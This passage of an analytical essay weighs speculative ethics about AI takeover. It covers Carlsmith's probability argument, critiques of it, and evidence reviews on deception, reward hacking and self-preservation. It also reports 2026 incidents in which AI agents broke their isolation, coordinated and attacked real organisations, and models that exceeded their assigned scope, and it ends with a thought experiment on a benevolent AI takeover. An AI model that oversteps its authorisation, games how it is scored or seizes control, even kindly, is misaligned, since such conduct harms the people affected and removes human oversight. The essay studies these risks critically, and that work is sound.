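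Cynthia Selin of Arizona State University called her reply *On Not Forgetting Futures*. De Jong counts her among those who value possible futures as an aid to reflection, even if they never come true. David Guston had worried earlier that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help perpetuate its injustices.

Nordmann could accept much of this, since he objects to imagined worlds only when people treat them as possible futures. Such worlds may be enough for a citizen who wants to know what to hope for, but an engineer choosing between two designs needs more. If one design is safer for children and the other for the elderly, she needs some idea of who will use the device.

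### Whether early ethics has changed designs

The defence assumes that early ethical work influences design, but there is little firm evidence for this. One good case comes from genetic engineering. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss experiments that moved genes between species. No one had been harmed, and the dangers were speculative. The scientists agreed to match their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, and for some experiments to use only microbes that could not survive outside a laboratory. The biologist Roy Curtiss then bred a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which American officials approved in 1976. Officials relaxed the rules over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

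In this case, worry about a merely possible danger led to the design of a crippled strain. But the people who worried also ran the laboratories, so they had far more influence than an outside ethicist would. Because no disaster occurred, nobody can say whether the strain prevented one.

The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a more recent example. Machine-learning systems, which learn rules from data, can discriminate against minorities if the data reflect past discrimination. Lazar says the harm so far has been less severe than readers of the research might have feared. He credits researchers who showed that carelessly built systems would be biased, proposed remedies, and argued against using systems that nobody could fix.

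The harm may not have been modest, since people often don't know when a program has treated them unfairly. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that was already widely used in American hospitals to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much a patient would cost, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The patients it passed over had no way of noticing this. The researchers calculated that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

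Even if the harm has been modest, factors other than warnings may explain why. Many organisations adopted machine learning slowly. Laws against discrimination already covered lenders and employers. Journalists exposed some bad systems already in use, and companies had commercial reasons to make their products more accurate.

The best evidence that research made a difference comes from face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for classifying faces as male or female. They misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a paper published in 2019, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Programs from two companies not in the original test, Amazon and Kairos, misclassified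 31.4% and 22.5% of these women.

The difference between the two groups suggests that public criticism made the three companies improve faster, although Amazon and Kairos had no earlier figures for comparison. The case supports testing real products and publishing the results, which Nordmann would also favour. But because these programs were already on sale, it provides little evidence about ethics that begins before a product exists.

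To establish Lazar's claim, researchers would need:

- a measure of the harm that includes people who never learned of it;
- dates showing that the warnings came before the design decisions;
- records or interviews in which designers say that the warnings changed what they did;
- a comparison with similar organisations that the warnings did not reach.

The most important comparison is with lenders who did not hear the warnings. Suppose that lenders who heard them cut the gap between their error rates for Black and white applicants from 10 percentage points to 4, while those who had not cut theirs from 10 to 7 over the same years. The warnings would then explain at most 3 points of the first group's 6-point reduction. Lenders who listen to ethicists may also be more careful in general, which would lower that figure further. On the published evidence, Lazar's explanation is plausible but unproven.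 Defenders of early warnings face a form of Dupuy's puzzle about the prophet of doom, since a successful warning and a false alarm can look the same afterwards.

### Promises that wait for a capability

Acting early can also do harm if people settle on the wrong design or the wrong rule. In 1865 the British Parliament limited road locomotives to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The rule was fairly reasonable for heavy steam engines on roads full of horses. Parliament later dropped the flag, but the speed limits and the requirement that someone walk in front still applied to the first light motor cars until a new law in 1896. Rules, like technologies, gain supporters who benefit from them, and these rules suited people who made their living from horses and railways.

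One answer is to promise early what to do *if* something happens, and to do it only then. Such a promise keeps the "if" that Nordmann accused ethicists of dropping. People can also make it before they have a commercial reason to refuse. The companies that develop the most advanced AI have made such promises since 2023. They name a dangerous capability, such as seriously helping someone make a biological weapon. They test their models for it and say which safeguards they will have in place before they go further.

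A promise like this matters only if the company still keeps it when doing so becomes expensive. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. It replaced that policy with a thoroughly rewritten version on 24 February 2026. The main change was that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, February 2026) both covered this change.

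Anthropic originally promised to pause if a model was too capable for its safeguards. In effect, it now promises to pause only if it is also well ahead of other companies. If several closely matched companies all adopted this rule, none would be well ahead, so none would pause. There is a serious argument for the change, because a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. But the competition already existed in 2023, and a promise that holds only while it is easy to keep gives the public little protection.

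The highest level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's policy, "Critical", covers roughly a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the 2025 version of the policy, OpenAI was to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Reuters (August 2026), in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, reported that OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra, and that it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the level. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began releasing a version that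 refuses advanced cyber requests.

The promise seems to have affected what OpenAI did, since it accepted restrictions when it could have avoided some trouble by rating the model lower. But OpenAI also wrote the definition, judged when the model met it, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough, all while preparing to sell the product. Much depends on those safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The previous model did so in 6.3%.

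Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also requires judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since helping a capable group is different from enabling a new kind of weapon, but an outsider cannot easily check where the boundary between them lies.

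Much of the restraint in the summer and autumn of 2026 followed accidents rather than thresholds. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July. It paused much more after another agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). These pauses are closer to Nordmann's adaptive institutions than to a promise made in advance. OpenAI's next decision was more anticipatory. It dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

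The obvious remedy for self-judgement is to let somebody else decide whether the "if" has come true. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, goes further in one respect by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines if they do not. But a company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented a revision like Anthropic's.

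## What AI takeover scenarios claim and what the evidence supports

An AI takeover means lasting control by AI systems against human will, but much of the evidence people cite for or against it concerns "loss of control", a phrase that also covers far milder events. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for any case where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. A program that ignores its instructions for a few hours before its developers switch it off could meet that definition.

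A scale proposed by Stix and colleagues in 2025 ranks loss-of-control events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to end. A *deviation* does little harm and is easy to end. A *bounded* loss of control does severe harm, but people can still end it. A *strict* loss of control does severe harm and is hard to end. A takeover would be a strict loss of control that nobody ever reverses.

### Misuse, accidents and gradual loss of influence

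If a general uses obedient AI weapons to seize a country, that is misuse of AI rather than an AI takeover. The difference matters because making AI more obedient would help prevent a takeover but would also help the general. Some cases could involve both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that people might deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think it deserves fewer restrictions. This would begin as misuse and become a takeover if the system then escaped their control too.

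A takeover also differs from an ordinary accident, because the system works against the people who try to stop it. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares it with a nuclear leak. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, and it can't outwit the cleaners. (Some writers use "accident" more broadly. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, apply it to any threat from a system that behaves in unintended ways, which includes takeover.)

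AI takeover is hardest to distinguish from a gradual loss of human influence. Banks, courts and ministries might each hand more decisions to software because it decides better than their staff, until nobody understands enough to take the decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues described a process of this kind in 2025, and it can happen without any AI system seizing control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) calls this passive, as opposed to active, loss of control, and treats speed as a separate matter. That seems right, since an AI system could also take over slowly. A loss of control is a takeover when AI systems resist or evade people's efforts to keep it.

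AI could take over without killing anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between three ways in which AI could disempower people: it could exercise power over them, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. In the third case, people might live comfortably and still have no say in that future.

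The loss must also be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires that people lose their influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. This makes the claim very hard to test, because even a dramatic failure would not count if people repaired it.

### The argument and Carlsmith's numbers

Writers divide the argument for expecting a takeover in different ways, but it generally needs five premises:

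1. People build very capable AI systems that make plans in pursuit of goals.
2. Some of these systems have aims that their makers did not intend.
3. Those systems seek power, because power would help them achieve their aims.
4. Safeguards fail to stop them.
5. People never regain control.

Premise 2 could come true in at least two ways. In *reward hacking*, a system exploits a flaw in how its trainers score it. If they reward reports that contain no visible errors, it may learn to hide its errors. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the trainers score the system correctly, but it learns a different goal that happens to earn the same scores in training. For example, if a coin is always at the right-hand end of the screen during training, a game-playing program may learn to run right rather than to find the coin, and nobody will notice the error until the coin is moved.

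Premise 3 rests on the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The argument treats domination as a means in the same way, so software could seek it without changing its purpose. This answers the objection by Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, that software with a predefined goal would have no reason to invent the concept of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. A better objection is that many goals give little reason to seek much power. For example, controlling a government would not help a robot whose only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee in the next five minutes.

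Vold and Harris set out an older version of the argument and reach the conclusion that it is *possible* to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. That conclusion is modest, and anyone who went straight from it to a demand for action would be making a mere possibility argument. Carlsmith tried to say how probable the outcome was. He wrote his report in April 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and considered the period up to 2070. He was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how power over people would affect those plans. He estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

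| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
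| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The takeover is complete by the fifth row. The last row is a value judgement, and Carlsmith gave it a probability below 100% because the AI systems might conceivably create a good future.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his total had risen above 10%. Small changes to his figures have a large effect. Raising three of them by ten percentage points (65% to 75% twice, and the first 40% to 50%) and two others by five doubles the total to about 10%. Carlsmith found that low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and that his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

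He also warned that people who multiply many probabilities tend to get a low answer, partly because they are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, and partly because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. To check for this, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, although he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the longer version. The calculation also leaves out other routes, such as systems that seek power even though nobody had a strong incentive to build them, for which he would have added a percentage point or two. He noted a possible bias in the other direction too, since most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

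Multiplying the probabilities is most useful for locating disagreements. A reader who finds 5% absurdly high or low can say which row they think is wrong, which is hard to do with a single overall forecast.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard philosophical case for AI risk is invalid. They reconstruct it as two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

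In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is *instrumental*, meaning skill at finding the means to a given goal. A Go program has superhuman instrumental intelligence but is harmless because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to see that it could also win by bribing its opponent or securing its electricity supply. That requires *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters, as an adult playing chess with a small child might do before deciding to let the child win. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that could step back far enough to think of bribery would stop before asking whether winning at Go is worth anything. They can find no notion of intelligence that is broad enough to make a program dangerous without also allowing it to reflect on ethics.

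Müller and Cannon consider two repairs to the argument. A defender could say that no goal is better than any other, so the system has nothing to discover by reflecting. But then the defender could not say that human extinction is really bad, and Müller and Cannon think anyone who relies on this view should state and justify it. Alternatively, the defender could say that the system might know what is right and not care. They regard this as possible but think it needs its own defence, and they point out that it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

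Defenders of the argument can accept that last point, because they need only claim that some very capable systems will in fact have harmful aims, not that *any* goal can go with any intelligence. Carlsmith argues this way. He observes that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and that intelligence and good aims might still go together in practice, but he doubts that they will, citing atrocities that intelligent humans have committed. Reflection may not change a system's aims either. A person who reconsiders one goal judges it by her other values, so a system whose other values are strange may reflect for a long time and keep the goal.

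The objection looks different now than it did in 2021 because of language models. Müller and Cannon listed thoughts that, on the argument's assumptions, a dangerous Go program could not have, such as that some things matter more than winning, or that killing people is bad. Current language models can write and fluently explain all of these thoughts. Whether they understand them is disputed, but their ability to produce moral reasoning evidently does not guarantee that they act on it. It is therefore less strange than it seemed that a system could know what is right without being motivated by it, or at least appear to from the outside. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

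Müller and Cannon still conclude that the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake. They also accept that powerful AI without general intelligence could do severe damage if people designed or used it badly. Their criticism succeeds against the argument they reconstruct but does not show that a takeover is improbable.

### Doubts about runaway growth

Many takeover scenarios include an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of academic writing on AI and existential risk, reports the philosopher David Thorstad's main objections to this idea. He argues that hardware is improving more slowly as transistors approach physical limits, that research yields less for each unit of effort, and that when one part of a process speeds up, another part tends to hold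 it back. Since the hypothesis is that machines will come to exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice, he thinks it needs "correspondingly extraordinary evidence".

The fact that AI can improve AI does not settle the dispute over whether the gains would level off or accelerate. Suppose that an AI system's first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to its ability on some scale. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each later round adds 10% more than the one before, the total gain after 20 rounds is about 573 points.

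Vold and Harris discuss other obstacles. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now one of the best-known people warning about AI, suggested in 2015 that all intelligence might hit a "wall of complexity". The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that a system might lack the resources or the motivation to improve itself.

Recent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*). This counts against predictions that progress would have slowed by now. But the index has since risen at a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year, and a runaway process would have kept accelerating. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though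 it used its own models to rate this. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks also has some support. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, published by MIT Sloan in September 2026, reported that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

If Thorstad is right, a single system is much less likely to overtake everyone within days. This affects Carlsmith's argument less, because he chose not to rely on an intelligence explosion. His argument only requires systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and they could reach that level gradually. Slower growth would still help by giving people more time to notice and correct failures.

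### What the academic literature leaves out

Thorstad is an exception in the literature that Bareis and colleagues reviewed. They searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 records. After removing 45 duplicates, they read the remaining abstracts, kept 110 articles for closer study, and analysed 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

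Almost none of the papers discussed the material, economic and institutional conditions that advanced AI depends on. Building it takes chips, data centres, electricity, investors and government permission, but most of the papers described AI as an independent agent whose abilities grow on their own. One exception, by Leggett, compared uncontrollable AI with a market economy that already manipulates people in pursuit of profit.

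Bareis and colleagues also found that probability estimates were very common in these papers, and the examples they give differ widely. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini speculated that progress in a certain kind of AI agent could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%, while Leonard Dung argued that AI *will* permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The reviewers think such numbers make authors look like experts on the future, and cite Nordmann's complaint about foreshortening.

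The omission matters because each missing condition is a step at which a scenario could fail. To run a million copies of itself, a system would need a million times the computing power, on machines that somebody owns and pays for. But conditions can also make a scenario more likely. Heavy investment and competition between countries would make people more likely to build powerful systems in a hurry.

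The review has limits, some of which Bareis and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only the two databases, and much of the debate about takeover takes place in books, preprints and reports. For example, Carlsmith's report, which Open Philanthropy published itself, discusses for several pages the resources a power-seeking system would need, including computing power, money, factories and human labour, and notes that a single chip factory costs billions of dollars. The search was also two years old by the autumn of 2026, so the review does not cover that year's incidents. Bareis and colleagues also go further than their findings allow when they conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories. If 81 papers fail to show that a scenario is plausible, it could still be plausible for reasons they left out.

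### What experiments had shown by mid-2025

Researchers have tried to turn the argument into testable claims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's premises in this way. One of its claims is that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which would let them behave well only while someone is checking.

Uuk and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to judge the results. They chose 19 studies of eight properties that writers on takeover consider important. Three of the authors rated every study on three questions: whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They then combined the ratings into a verdict on each property:

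| Verdict | Properties |
|---|---|
| Weakly plausible | Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, strategic deception |
| Speculative | Copying itself without help |
| Weakly implausible | Awareness of its own situation |

"Plausible" here describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues stress that it is not a probability. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. In several experiments, models pretended to share their trainers' aims or schemed against instructions. But researchers had often set up the situation to provoke this behaviour, and it is unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or imitating patterns in their training data. Only two studies covered self-copying, and their results conflicted.

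No study gave strong evidence that its findings would hold in real use. This may never change for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape and survive would require letting it try. Weak evidence therefore means something different here than in a drug trial, where researchers could run a better one.

Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which could have biased the result towards alarm because striking demonstrations attract more attention than studies that find nothing. Three of the six authors, including Uuk, list the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, among their affiliations. Their verdict was still no stronger than "weakly plausible", which is some reason to trust it. However, it applies only to systems available up to the middle of 2025, and evidence from outside the laboratory emerged in the following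 year.

### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

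Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them.

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra took place entirely in simulation, but the model went outside its assignment more than four times as often as its predecessor. That is discouraging for anyone who hoped that more capable systems would follow instructions more closely.

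These events support some premises much more than others. They are good evidence for premise 1, since hundreds of agents worked together for days on a difficult task. They also support a modest version of premise 2, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack a real company, and the agents' interest in how the test was scored is close to what researchers mean by reward hacking. But the agents were in a hacking test, so people had already set them to break into something, and only the choice of target was unintended. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence, because the mistakes in setting up the tests may explain much of what its models did.

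The evidence for premise 3 is thin. The agents gained access to systems they had no permission to enter, which is a kind of power, and they apparently sought it as a means to something else, as the argument predicts. But neither METR nor OpenAI describes an attempt to keep that power or extend it to people. Safeguards failed for a time, which bears on premise 4. The isolation did not work, and the developer took a week after the attack ended to learn that its own agents were responsible, time in which a more ambitious system could do a lot.

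Nothing in these reports supports premise 5, since they show no attempt at lasting control and no ability to achieve it. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the July attack was a deviation, or at most a bounded loss of control. The damage was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth row, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

How people respond to failures is also evidence. Carlsmith expected early failures to act as warnings, after which people might change laws, products and safety practices, and he thought this could well be enough to avert catastrophe. OpenAI did pause training and later shelved a model. The events of 2026 are therefore consistent both with failures getting worse until people can no longer contain them and with people learning from early failures.

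Events that are likely under both stories should change our minds only a little. Suppose someone gave takeover a probability of 10% at the start of 2026. She thinks incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening if the world is heading for a takeover and a 60% chance if it is not. After the incidents, her probability should rise to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. To justify a much larger change, she would have to think such incidents were very unlikely in a world that avoids takeover, and it is hard to see why they would be.

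In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic rated the risk of harm from a model's unintended aims, known as misalignment, as low. The incidents are compatible with that rating, because a model can occasionally exceed its instructions without being able to do anything catastrophic. But the company was assessing its own product, and a rating of a present model is weak evidence about its successors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that testing abilities alone will not settle how great the risk is, because a system must also be inclined to use its abilities against people's intentions. The incidents are worrying mainly because they concern inclination, about which researchers had the least evidence.

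### The spread of forecasts

Forecasts of the outcome itself vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The table gives the median answers, with Carlsmith's revised estimate for comparison:

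| Who | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | over 10% |

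The two rows for AI researchers cannot both be right. Failing to control AI is only one way in which AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Grace and colleagues put the questions to different groups, and the more specific wording apparently made the danger easier to imagine. This suggests that many researchers had no settled estimate and a difference of a few percentage points between surveys means very little. The difference between 0.38% and 10% is harder to dismiss, although the questions were not the same. All these forecasts predate the incidents of 2026.

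Newer forecasts mostly concern when very capable AI will arrive. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus forecast that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June, reported that experts gave an 80% chance that most of their panel would agree by 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Part of the gap between these dates and the Metaculus forecast comes from definitions, since the Institute's AI must beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

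If advanced AI arrived earlier, there would be less time to prepare, but that alone would not make takeover likely. Raising Carlsmith's probability for the first premise from 65% to 100%, with his other figures unchanged, increases his overall estimate only from about 5% to about 8%. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about the later premises.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some evidence about where optimists and pessimists differ on existential risk from AI. The study used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts or values. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist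 Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they differ over how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear after each breakthrough, as they have throughout history. Yampolskiy replies that an existential risk allows no second chance, and that keeping AI safe permanently would be like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of errors for a century.

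Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, and they may not have stated their real reasons. But the finding fits the evidence. Experiments and incidents have shown a good deal about what AI systems can do and something about what they tend to do, but no failure so far has been nearly large enough to show whether people could recover from one.

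## Whether the defences cover AI takeover

On the present evidence, anyone who writes about AI takeover is still doing speculative ethics. Philosophers developed the four defences mostly for nanotechnology and human enhancement. Whether they also cover takeover depends on what someone wants to do about it:

- **Study it:** work out how a takeover might happen, how bad it would be and what would prevent it.
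- **Give it priority:** put it ahead of other problems, such as pandemics or biased medical software, when sharing out money and attention.
- **Restrict people because of it:** forbid or limit what companies, researchers or users may do.

Studying a risk takes little beyond researchers' time. Prioritising it takes resources away from other causes, and a restriction binds people who may not accept the reasons for it, so a restriction generally needs much better evidence than a study does. A government can pay a few astronomers to track asteroids without ranking asteroids above heart disease or restricting what anyone does.

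### What the stakes can justify

Roache's argument that value matters more than likelihood easily justifies some study of AI takeover. Even if the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is only 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, that amounts to about 30 million expected deaths among eight billion people.

Priority is harder to justify because it depends on how much the work would achieve. If a foundation could save 2,000 lives by spending a certain sum on malaria nets, a takeover project with the same budget would have to lower the chance of human extinction by one in four million to do as well. Nobody could measure so small a change, and the project might even raise the risk, for instance by making a dangerous system look safe enough to sell. A funder who wants to put takeover first therefore needs some reason, other than the size of the catastrophe, to think that a particular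 project would help.

Swoboda and colleagues examine an argument that work on AI takeover needs hardly any dedicated funding. On this view, AI can threaten humanity only in combination with familiar human failings, such as carelessness, greed and bad regulation. People already have good reasons to reduce these failings, and doing so would also deal with the threat.

Swoboda and colleagues answer that several research groups might each act reasonably and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. If a defender called the lack of coordination a human failing too, every harm from technology would count as one, and the argument would no longer help anyone decide what to fix. Swoboda and colleagues also suggest that people may have to study takeover to find out which failings matter most. This seems right. Staff who isolate a test system badly have made an ordinary mistake, but they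 need some idea of what the system might do to see that the mistake is dangerous. This supports a modest amount of study rather than a large budget.

Anyone who uses expected value to justify restricting people's conduct would have to subtract from the expected benefit whatever those people would lose. They would also have to answer people who think some rights should not give way to expected totals at all.

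### A kindly takeover

Value clarification requires no forecast, so it can be applied to AI takeover as readily as to any other subject. Suppose that an AI system already runs many of the world's power grids, banks and armies, and that over one weekend it takes control of the rest without being asked and without killing anyone. Nobody can remove it, but it governs better than any government ever has. It ends poverty and war, cures most diseases, and mostly leaves people to live as they like.

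Many people will feel that something has gone wrong here, even though everyone is better off. We can try to find out what by changing one feature at a time.

Suppose the system kills a million people who resist and then governs just as kindly. This is clearly worse, but someone who also objected to the original case, in which nobody dies, cannot have been objecting to deaths. Swoboda and colleagues propose that in the debate about AI, "existential risk" should mean mainly the risk of extinction, although philosophers also use the term for dystopias from which humanity could never recover. If a kindly takeover is very bad even without deaths, their usage leaves out an important risk.

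**Consent.** Suppose the system holds a referendum first, and 80% of voters agree to hand over power. That seems better, but the other 20% did not agree, and nor did anyone born later. The system might also have won because it is more persuasive than any human politician. Now suppose instead that it did not campaign and people had ten years to study the proposal. If this second vote seems to justify the handover much more, we care about the judgement behind people's consent as well as the consent itself.

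**Reversibility.** Now suppose that people can dismiss the system at any election and that it would obey. Strictly speaking this is no longer a takeover, and much of the objection to it disappears. But people could want the power of dismissal for either of two reasons. It insures them against the system's mistakes, and it lets them govern themselves. To separate these, we can stipulate that the system never makes a mistake and will never become unkind. Someone who still wants to be able to dismiss it values self-government for its own sake, even if people would do it worse. (We should not rely too heavily on this answer, because it is hard to believe the stipulation while thinking about the case.)

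People can also have the formal power to dismiss an AI system but be unable to manage without it. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Seth Lazar argues that a superintelligent system could be safe and share our values, yet still end democratic self-rule. Each time people hand over a task, they risk losing the ability to do it themselves. Suppose that after 60 years of good government by AI, nobody alive has run a hospital or drafted a budget without it. People could vote to dismiss the AI, but the result might be a famine. Lazar concludes that a company aiming at safe superintelligence puts democratic freedom at risk unless it considers how the public could keep meaningful and lasting control.

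Suppose that under the system's rule people gradually stop having children, and the last human dies contentedly in 2300. In one version, the machines that remain feel nothing and go on generating electricity that benefits no one. In another, they are conscious and curious, enjoy one another's company, and remember us fondly. If the second version seems much less bad, part of what we feared losing was minds and what they do, rather than our species.

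Bareis and colleagues report a proposal of this kind. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest preparing for our possible extinction by creating "heirs", humanoid robots that would imitate our most important characteristics. Imitation may not be enough, since a robot could imitate grief without feeling any. Someone who objects even to conscious heirs may be concerned that people had no say in being replaced, which again raises the question of consent.

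### Whether a kind master is still a master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that we would be unfree under an AI ruler even if it were kind. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in her choices without having to respect her interests as she sees them. A dog with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only while the owner allows it. Humans ruled by a kind AI would be in the same position, since domination depends on what the master *could* do.

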